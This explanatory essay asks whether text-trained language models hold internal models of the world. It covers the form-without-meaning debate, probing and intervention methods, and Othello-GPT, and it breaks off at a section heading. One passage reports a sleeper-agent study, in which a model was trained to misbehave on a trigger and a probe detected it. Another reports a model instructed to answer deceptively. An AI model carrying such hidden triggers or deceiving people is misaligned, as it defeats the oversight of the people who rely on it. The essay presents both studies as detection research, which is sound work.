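# Do language models have internal models of the world and of morality? What probing shows, and whether it answers the form-without-meaning objection

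## What does it mean to say that a text-trained model has form without meaning?

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that learns from a large quantity of text to predict how a text continues. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a network trained this way can learn what words mean, or only how words pattern with other words. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on the point. In the best-known sceptical argument, published in 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University claimed that text supplies the form of language and never its meaning. Critics of software that issues moral verdicts soon cited them. Researchers have since found structure inside trained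 networks that seems to correspond to things in the world, such as the position of pieces on a game board, the location of cities, or whether a statement is true. People have used the phrase "form without meaning" for at least three different objections, and whether these findings answer the objection depends on which one is meant.

### How a language model works

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often billions of them) so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines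 a language model as any system trained to predict strings, whether it is given only the text before a gap or the text on both sides.

A language model has layers between its input and output, often several dozen. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The numbers that the model computes at a given layer while it processes a text are its activations. Engineers don't decide what the activations stand for. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, describe them as a byproduct of training the model to predict the next token. Finding out what information they carry requires examining them.

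A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, since a text could continue that way. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations and, most prominently, people's ratings of rival answers. The distinction matters because the objection is about systems that learn only from text. Human ratings give a model information about whether an answer succeeded as communication, and Cheng and Cotterell point out that raw text contains no such information.

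### Bender and Koller's argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding; Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. It defines meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is written M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. For example, when a speaker calls out "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

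A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, links each expression to its conventional meaning s, the part of its meaning that stays constant whenever people use it. Bender and Koller require only that s have an interpretation, such as a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world, and do not commit to a theory of what s is. In conversation, the speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent. The listener recovers that meaning, then uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to work out the intent. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera. The listener has to infer from Napoleon's name that the photographer wants a pose with a hand tucked inside a coat.

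The argument is that a text corpus contains expressions but neither intents nor conventional meanings, so a system trained only on the corpus lacks the signal it would need to learn M or C. More text would not supply that signal, because it would only add more expressions.

Bender and Koller illustrate the objection with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and in time learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. It has never seen the islands and could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day it cuts the cable and starts to answer A in B's place. Small talk goes well because its function is mainly social and it only needs to be coherent. Then A sends instructions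 for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus can only draw on B's replies to similarly worded messages, perhaps about mangos and nails, and sends back "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this, but in Bender and Koller's view the reply makes sense only because A interprets it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and asks for help building a weapon. The octopus cannot help, and if A survived, A would realize that the replies were not coming from B.

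The story resembles John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in books. Searle granted that the room's answers might be indistinguishable from a Chinese speaker's, but denied that this amounted to understanding. Later discussions often miss that Bender and Koller go further, saying that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

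Bender and Koller also give two tighter thought experiments, which don't require the model to reason or be helpful as the octopus must. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and must then give a program's output. (Researchers later built a real experiment on this pattern.) In the other, a model trains on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must then say how many dogs in a given picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call the tests ridiculous and unfair, and say their point is that the tasks are impossible because of what the training data leave out. They also cite evidence that infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a live speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio.

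Bender and Koller make a narrower claim than many readers suppose. They allow that a learner could acquire meaning from text combined with photographs or records of successful interaction, to the extent that those carry the speaker's intent. They exempt systems trained on labelled tasks, such as datasets that mark one sentence as following from another, because the labels go beyond form. They also concede that GitHub contains unit tests, small programs that pair inputs with expected outputs, and that the meaning of Java "could conceivably be learned" from these, provided someone first equips the learner to recognise unit tests. That condition looks like the weakest step in the paper. A unit test is itself text, and learning how programs relate to their expected results would help a model predict that text.

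Bender and Koller also anticipated the reply that matters most for interpretability research: "But aren't neural representations meaning too?" They agree that a network's internal representations capture some things, such as which words are similar in meaning, but they call similarity "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". They argue that the representations are not conventional meanings, because they lack interpretations, and are not communicative intents, because they would not be enough to build a coconut catapult. This was a fair summary of the findings in 2020. But the claim that representations lack interpretations is partly empirical. If a pattern of activations were found to track a state of affairs closely enough to be checked for accuracy, the claim would need a new defence.

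Cheng and Cotterell have since given the part of the argument that concerns intent a precise form. They treat the intended meaning, the utterance and the context as random variables, and measure uncertainty by entropy, H (roughly, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle the matter). The uncertainty about a speaker's intent that remains once one has the utterance splits into two parts:

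H(intent | utterance) = H(intent | utterance, context) + I(intent; context | utterance)

The H term on the right is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who knows both the words and the context. The I term is the information about the intent that the context adds to the words. From this, Cheng and Cotterell derive an upper limit on the probability of recovering the intent from any representation of the utterance, including the activations of a perfect learner with unlimited text. If there are four possible intents and the utterance leaves them equally likely, the limit is 25%, the same as guessing.

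However, the theorem is too weak to establish the conclusion of the octopus story. It would apply even to a fluent English speaker who found the same words on an anonymous slip of paper, and that person knows English. The context, as they define it, also includes the earlier conversation, which a language model does read. The model still cannot recover the part of a speaker's intent that depends on circumstances nobody wrote down.

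### The stochastic parrot

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* gave the argument the phrase that carried it to a wide public. The paper is mostly about other matters, including the energy use of large models and the biases in uncurated web text. In its sixth section, Bender and colleagues argue that machine text seems meaningful because readers supply the coherence themselves. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Just before that, they make the stronger claim that text from a language model is not grounded in communicative intent, in "any model of the world", or in any model of the reader's state of mind.

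Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine cannot do so. This is a reasonable ground for denying communicative intent, but a much weaker one for denying a model of the world. A program could build a usable model of the tides from a century of printed tide tables without ever sharing a thought with anyone. The 2020 paper did not explicitly deny a model of the world either. It made the different, more careful claim that representations lack interpretations.

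Bender has not withdrawn the position. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary that disagrees with it, quotes a 2025 work in which Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna say the models "only manipulate the form of language", without understanding or communicative intent. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a May 2026 blog post, Bender describes following the phrase "stochastic parrots" on social media since the 2021 paper that introduced it, at first out of a linguist's interest in how new phrases develop. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, note that people now apply the phrase to models very different from those the 2021 paper discussed, and often take it to imply that such systems can never get beyond surface statistics.

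### From meaning to moral judgment

The objection reached ethics through Delphi, a system introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), whose public demonstration site received more than four million queries. Jiang and colleagues took an existing language model with 11 billion parameters and trained it further on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. Given a short description of a situation, Delphi outputs a moral verdict. It outputs that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. On situations held back from training, Delphi matched the human judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned from web text without this moral training. Jiang and colleagues concluded that exposure to the web does not give a model moral sense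 and that developers have to teach it explicitly. They described Delphi as a descriptive model, meaning that it predicts what people judge.

Zeerak Talat, Hagen Blix and four co-authors replied within weeks with *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), which calls the enterprise "rooted in a category error". The error they mean is treating moral judgments as something to average, not confusing form with meaning, as some readers have assumed. Their example is a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close, which was possible because the ox had a weight to estimate. They argue that morality has no single answer of that kind for a crowd to converge on, and that the average of a society's judgments may simply record its prejudices. A revised version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), refers to "multiple category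 errors" and names two: misunderstanding the difference between describing norms and prescribing them, and treating morality as a test to pass.

Talat and colleagues do object to how Delphi handles language. Delphi receives a snippet of text in place of a situation, so its judgment depends on whether it can interpret the snippet. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the last three words might name the weapon or describe the victim. "Should I do my homework?" may be a question about rules, goals or desires, and only the question about rules is an ethical one. These are problems of ambiguity and missing context, which more text could in principle reduce. Talat and colleagues draw on Bender and Koller only in a passage on agency. There they argue that ethics requires debate, that debate requires agency, and that language models mimic without understanding (citing the parrots paper) and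 lack communicative intent (citing Bender and Koller). They use Bender and Koller's conclusion as one premise in an argument about who can take part in moral debate and who answers for a verdict. They do not repeat the octopus argument, and their point about the ox does not depend on it.

Bender and Koller's argument also may not apply to Delphi. They exempt labelled data, and that exemption seems to fit Delphi, which learned from situations paired with people's verdicts. GPT-3, which did badly, is a clearer example of a model trained on form alone.

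### Three readings of the objection

On one reading, the objection is a prediction about behaviour: a model that learns only from form will eventually fail some sufficiently sensitive test, as the octopus does when asked for help with a bear. This failure prediction separates Bender and Koller's argument from Searle's, and we can check it by looking at what models output.

The no-world-model claim is that nothing inside the model represents the world the text is about, so its fluent output comes only from regularities among words. The parrots paper states this most plainly. The claim could be false even if the failure prediction were true, since a model might contain a picture of the world that is too crude to keep it from failing on hard cases.

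The definitional claim is that nothing researchers find inside a form-only model could count as meaning, because meaning is a relation to things outside language and the model has had no contact with them. This reading follows from Bender and Koller's definitions of M and C, plus the premise that training on text establishes neither. Philosophers have disputed that premise and have also asked whether reference to outside things is the only kind of meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, argues that models may have what Gottlob Frege called sense even if they lack reference.

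Writers on both sides switch between these readings without saying so, sometimes within a paragraph. Bender and Koller do this when they discuss machine translation. Some systems had begun to learn translation from separate texts in two languages, without translated pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems ever matched those trained on pairs, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. This turns their forecast into a definition, because any test a model passes then counts as one that doesn't require meaning.

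### How the failure prediction has fared

GPT-2 did badly on Bender and Koller's own examples. In December 2019 they typed A's plea about the bear into GPT-2, a base model that was then among the best available, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" When they rewrote the plea as a story in which a survivalist gives advice, one continuation was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". They also asked for three plus five. Four continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and the fifth was fiction with no number in it. They wrote that GPT-2 could not do this sum, and that they would argue the same of "any pure LM".

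The arithmetic forecast failed almost immediately. GPT-3, a base model released the same year as their paper, reliably added two-digit numbers when its prompt included a few worked sums. Today's assistants answer the bear plea with usable advice, including what to do with the sticks, and they translate between major languages at least as well as the specialised systems of 2020. *Large language models have learned to use language* cites work in which a model passed the Turing test, which the octopus was supposed to fail.

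A defender can reply, with some merit, that the strongest systems of 2026 learn from more than form. Post-training adds human judgments, many models also learn from images, and web text contains many side-by-side translations, so pointing to a current assistant does not amount to running the strict version of the translation test. Bender and Koller said from the start that other kinds of data could supply meaning. But the reply does not rescue the claim about arithmetic, and it makes the prediction depend on base models, where the evidence also leans against it.

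Zimmerman and colleagues tried to separate surface statistics from meaning. They described invented languages with rare or unattested features in ordinary prose, gave no sample sentences, and asked five models to write or translate according to the descriptions. Familiar word patterns would therefore work against the correct output. Across three families of rules, with 50 outputs per model per rule, the models shifted in the direction the instructions called for, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Llama, the only base model, shifted less than the others. Zimmerman and colleagues present this as an existence proof and say they have not found human-like understanding, which seems right. The result is strong evidence against the view that models are parrots that only recombine phrases. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument, since following a written rule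 to produce more writing involves only text.

It is harder to judge whether language models pass the photograph test. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews findings that researchers can map the vectors a language model assigns to words onto the vectors a vision model assigns to pictures, well enough to retrieve the right visual concept. This suggests that text carries some information about how things look. But when researchers fit the map on known pairs of words and pictures, they supply the link between the two that the thought experiment leaves out.

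### Why probing bears mainly on the no-world-model claim

None of this behaviour shows how a model produces it. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge this; they infer that some abstraction is involved but do not identify its nature. Learning more requires examining the model's activations, usually with a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property from them.

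Probing adds little on the failure prediction, which we can settle by looking at a model's outputs. It cannot by itself refute the definitional claim, which already allows for any internal structure a probe might find. But it could refute the claim that models have no world model, because that claim is about what is missing inside them. A footnote in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that, strictly speaking, Bender and Koller ask whether models understand expressions, which is a separate question from whether models have internal representations of the non-linguistic world.

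Bender and Koller did not object to probing as a method. They cite probes that recovered grammatical agreement and sentence structure from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and they count those findings as form. A probe therefore challenges the claim that language models have no world model only if it recovers something that is not a property of the text, such as the position of a piece on a board that the text never depicts. The model must also use that information to choose the next word. Bender and colleagues wrote that a model's text is not *grounded* in any model of the world, which would still be true if an outsider could read a map of the world from the activations but the map had no effect on the text.

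## How do researchers look for a concept inside a model, and what can a probe show?

Researchers can test whether a model has an internal picture of some situation by trying to read the situation off the model's activations, or by altering the activations and seeing what happens to the output. Most published findings come from reading activations, which takes little effort but gives results that are easy to overinterpret.

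### From activations to a direction

To build a probe, a researcher collects texts and labels each one for the property of interest, for example whether it describes a wrong act. The researcher then runs the model on every text, leaving its parameters alone, and saves the activations at one layer, often at the last token. Each text becomes a list of numbers, h, usually thousands of them. A linear probe turns h into a probability:

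p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The weight vector w has one number for each number in h. To compute w · h, we multiply each number in w by the matching number in h and add up the results. The constant b is added to that sum, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the w and b that make the probe's probabilities best match the labels, and the researcher then tests the probe on texts left out of training. For a quantity such as latitude, the researcher omits the sigmoid, and the probe is an ordinary linear regression.

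A simpler method needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the texts that have the property, averages those of the texts that lack it, and subtracts:

v = mean(h | wrong) − mean(h | neutral)

This is the difference-in-means direction, and v · h gives a score for any new text. Both methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of interpretability research, treats this hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

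Suppose, as a toy example, that a model's activations have only two numbers.

| Sentence | Label | Activation h | Score v · h |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stabbed a stranger for his wallet | wrong | (5, 2) | 19 |
| They beat the prisoner to make him talk | wrong | (4, 4) | 20 |
| She set fire to a rival's shop | wrong | (3, 3) | 15 |
| He posted a letter | neutral | (0, 1) | 2 |
| She watered the plants | neutral | (1, 0) | 3 |
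| They cleared the table | neutral | (2, 2) | 10 |

The wrong acts average (4, 3) and the neutral ones (1, 1), so v = (4, 3) − (1, 1) = (3, 2). The point halfway between the two averages scores 11.5. With this score as the cut-off, all six sentences fall on the correct side. A new sentence, "He punched the cashier", has the activation (4, 2). It scores 3 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 16, which is above the cut-off, so it is classified as wrong. For a probe with w = (3, 2) and b = −11.5, the probability that the act is wrong is σ(16 − 11.5) = σ(4.5), or about 0.99.

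### What else the direction could be tracking

All three wrong acts in the table are also violent. Suppose that in this model the first number rises with violent words and the second with wrongness. "The surgeon cut open the patient's chest" is then at (4, 1) and scores 14, so the direction classifies it as wrong. "She forged her aunt's will" is at (1, 3) and scores 9, so the direction classifies it as neutral. The direction gives more weight to violence than to wrongness, which the original six sentences could not have shown because violence and wrongness always occurred together in them.

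AUROC, the usual summary statistic, can hide the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On the six original sentences it is 1.0. Adding the surgeon and the forger lowers it to 0.875 (14 of the 16 possible pairs are in the right order), which would still be a respectable result in a paper. On the surgeon and the forger alone it is 0, because the negative example scores higher than the positive one.

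In the toy case, the researcher can fix this by balancing the data. Suppose she adds violent but acceptable acts centred on (4, 1) and non-violent wrongs centred on (1, 3), in the same numbers as the original groups. The averages become (2.5, 3) for wrong acts and (2.5, 1) for the rest. The difference is now (0, 2), so violence has cancelled out. With a real model, nobody knows in advance what the numbers stand for, and researchers can only balance the confounds they think of.

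Even a near-perfect AUROC does not show which property a probe is detecting. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. They took the difference between the model's average activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The resulting direction picked out triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even though they had used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour to find it. That makes the direction useful for detecting the behaviour, but their explanation was that triggered and untriggered inputs formed such distant clusters that many directions would separate them.

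### Finding features without labels

Researchers must decide what to look for before they train a probe, but not before they train a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes more features than its activations have numbers by giving the features overlapping directions. If the hypothesis is right, a single number would respond to several unrelated things, so inspecting the numbers one at a time would reveal little.

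The autoencoder is a small separate network. Its encoder converts h into a much longer list z, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry in z. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous non-zero entries in z, so only a few features are active for any one text. Researchers, or a language model they use, then examine the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "investment bank" or "river bank".

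A feature's name is a guess, and features are less stable than published lists of them suggest. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half stay the same when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. A feature can also miss cases it appears to cover. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. Barez and colleagues suggest that methods using labelled data, such as probes, may be more reliable for finding a concept chosen in advance.

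### Changing the activations

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

In the toy model, adding the balanced direction (0, 2) to "He posted a letter" moves it from (0, 1) to (0, 3), where it scores as high on wrongness as the average wrong act. If the model uses that score, it should continue the text as if the letter were something bad. Adding a random direction of the same length provides a comparison, because any large enough change can disturb the output.

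In one version of activation patching, described by Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers overwrite some of a model's activations with ones saved from a different input and observe the effect. For example, a researcher could save the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then run "The Colosseum is in the city of" and insert the saved activations at the landmark's name. If the output changes from Rome to Paris, the inserted activations carried information about location that the model used. Researchers can test a probe's direction by patching only the part of the activation that lies along it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that varying the inserted material and the output measure could lead to different interpretations.

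Erasure removes a direction instead:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the direction w = (0, 2) from the activation (4, 3) leaves (4, 0), which keeps the violence component but not the wrongness component. In a real model, other directions often still predict the property, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeatedly trained a probe and removed the direction it had found. They stopped when no linear probe could do meaningfully better than guessing the most common label. Then they compared how much worse the model did at its task with how much worse it did after removing the same number of random directions.

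### A ladder of evidence

These methods support claims of different strength, which can be arranged as a ladder.

| Rung | What the researcher shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe predicts the property on texts it has not seen | The wording gives the property away, or the probe works it out for itself |
| Beyond the wording | The probe clearly beats a classifier that sees only simple features of the text | The probe relies on a subtler cue peculiar to this dataset |
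| Transfer | A probe trained on one kind of material works on another | Both kinds share a cue, or the model never uses the information |
| Use | Changing the activations changes the output as predicted | The change also altered something else, and that moved the output |

These levels of evidence need not come in order, since an intervention can succeed along a direction that transfers badly. The level needed also depends on the purpose. For the sleeper-agent alarm, which only has to detect, decodability on the relevant inputs is enough. Refuting the claim that language models have no world model requires evidence that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues accordingly recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, and advise against relying on probes alone to claim that a model uses a concept or to judge whether a model is safe.

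### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what was readily available in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the standard check. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates the transformers now in use, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same at every occurrence. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which tag went with which word. They called the gap between the part-of-speech score and the control score *selectivity*.

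A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe was barely better on real parts of speech but much better on the random tags. A linear probe also reached 96.3% when Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained upper layers with untrained ones, which makes 97.2% seem much less impressive. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang suggested comparing them to "craftspeople", whose results depend on their skill as well as on the material.

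*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks nothing like language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the task gives it the same random tag every time. There is a deeper disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot hold more information about a property than the text does. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports the argument that the most complex probe therefore gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. But a powerful enough probe could work out a board position from a list of moves with no help from the model. For the question of world models, the interesting finding is that the model has already computed the position and stored it in a form that a simple probe can read. This is a good reason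 to give linear probes more weight, although a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent.

Belinkov also notes that random word tags suit properties of words, but it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. This matters for probes of truth and wrongness, which are properties of whole sentences. Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the correct answer when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than the control probes,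 by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Control tasks measure what a probe can memorise. They do not measure how much the text gives away, which was the trouble with the violent sentences. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a declared set of simple input features already reaches, such as counts of short character or word sequences. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

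normalised score = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an invented case, a probe's accuracy is 0.90, the floor is 0.80 and the ceiling is 1. The result is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5, which means the probe recovers half of what the simple features miss. With the same accuracy, a floor of 0.60 would give 0.75, and a floor of 0.95 would give −1, meaning the probe does worse than the simple features alone. In the toy example, a list of violent words sorts the six original sentences perfectly, so the floor is 1.0. That leaves no headroom, and no probe score on those sentences could show anything beyond vocabulary.

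Garg applied the method to a published study whose probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an assistant model. The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, while a classifier given only short word sequences from the conversations scored between 0.92 and 0.98. Every probe's score fell within the classifier's margin of error. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether the model has an internal picture of its user, and Garg does not conclude that it lacks one. The floors account for some well-known results on Othello boards, places and truth, but not others.

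The normalised score depends on the choice of floor and ceiling, which a reader should check. In the invented example, a richer set of simple features might raise the floor from 0.80 to 0.85 and cut the normalised score from 0.5 to 0.33. Garg recommends declaring the features before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several floors where there is no obvious choice. When the ceiling is unknown, as it often is for language models, Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower the normalised score. If the true ceiling in the example were 0.95, the normalised score would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67.

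A normalised score measures how well a probe can decode a concept. Garg states that the method does not test whether the model relies on what the probe finds, so even a score of 1 would not show whether it does.

### Information that is present but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks hold information their task never requires. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe read tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, both accuracies fell to about 63%. In an artificial task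 on strings of letters, a probe could detect a letter that the researchers had inserted at random. They speculate that a probe shows only that a network encodes something correlated with the property. Their smaller networks kept less irrelevant information, which suggests that today's far larger models have room for a great deal of it.

Elazar and colleagues tested directly whether BERT uses the information a probe finds. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing information about basic parts of speech cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure reduced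 word-prediction accuracy, though six is too few to establish much.

The result on phrase boundaries is narrower than later citations tend to imply. It comes from BERT's final layer, with the word to be predicted left visible. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, the same erasure lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random control did. They also suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. In general, a model can encode a property in several ways, so it may still use the property even when an erasure doesn't lower accuracy.

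The same gap appears in recent models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probes with at least 99.9% accuracy at every layer of two models that handle both images and text, but interventions affected the two models differently. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction at one layer had a strong and selective effect of 33 percentage points. In BAGEL, the equivalent intervention had no significant effect, and changing sixteen directions at once had no selective effect.

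A direction that influences the output may still contain parts that do nothing. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and split a probe for truth in the model into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them and separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. On statements held back from the ranking, the gap was narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%, so the difference is probably smaller than the first figures suggest. Still, a successful steering experiment does not show that the model uses everything its probe detects.

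## Does a model trained on game moves build an internal board?

Board games are a cleaner test than ordinary text of whether a model represents a situation and uses that representation. A game's written record lists the moves but never shows the board, so a model that contains a board must have worked it out. Anyone who knows the rules can compute the true position after each move, which gives researchers exact labels for a probe and an exact prediction of what should happen when they change the model's internal position. Most of this research uses Othello.

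### What the list of moves leaves out

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player who cannot trap anything misses a turn.

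The record gives only the square of each new disc and leaves out the flips. One row of a board is enough to show the problem:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | white | black | white | white | empty | empty |
| Black plays E | white | black | black | black | black | empty |
| White plays F | white | white | white | white | white | white |

The record of these two moves is "E, F". Someone who started from the first position and only added the new discs would get B and E wrong, and would miss that C and D had changed colour twice. On a full-size board, one move can flip discs in several directions, some far from the new disc. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on the configuration of discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

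### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. It had eight layers, 512 numbers in each activation, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. All its parameters were random at first, so it started with no information that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board. The main training set was 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. For a separate model, they used about 140,000 championship games between people, with a fifth set aside for testing.

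On new games, the synthetic model's top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy and 5.17% for the championship model. To check whether the model was recalling games from its training data, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games. A new model trained on 20 million of the remaining games had an error rate of 0.02%. This rules out recall of whole games, but the model could still be using rules of thumb that pick legal moves without a complete internal board.

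Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% for the best linear probe on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. A flexible probe can compute a property that isn't explicit in the activations, but the untrained network provides a check on this, because its activations also carry some information about the moves. The same kind of probe got at least 25.4% of squares wrong on that network. Training had therefore made the board much easier to recover from the activations, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored it in a nonlinear form.

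### Editing the internal board

To find out whether the model used this board to choose moves, Li and colleagues changed it and looked at what the model predicted next:

1. They ran the model on an unfinished game and used the nonlinear probe to read the board, B, from the activations at the last move.
2. They changed one disc, for example from white to black, to define a target board, B′, on which different moves are legal.
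3. They adjusted the activations at one layer, h, until the probe read B′ from them. The model's parameters and the list of moves stayed the same.
4. They let the model compute the next layer. This brought back some information about the original board from earlier moves, so they made the edit again, and did so at every layer up to the last.
5. They took the model's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

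The adjustment in step 3 uses gradient descent:

h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h

L measures how far the probe's output is from B′. The gradient ∂L/∂h points in the direction that increases L fastest, so subtracting α ∂L/∂h from h, for a small α, brings the probe's output closer to B′.

In 1,000 test cases, Li and colleagues found that the model's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors when judged against B′ before the edit, and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, the target was a board that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These impossible boards are the strongest part of the evidence because no training game passes through them, so the model could not have memorised which moves to make there. A large enough disturbance would change any model's output, but it would be very unlikely to produce the right list of legal moves for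 one of these boards.

The same technique shows which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's top move changed. In the synthetic model, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense for a model trained on games people were trying to win.

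### Why "black" and "white" were the wrong labels

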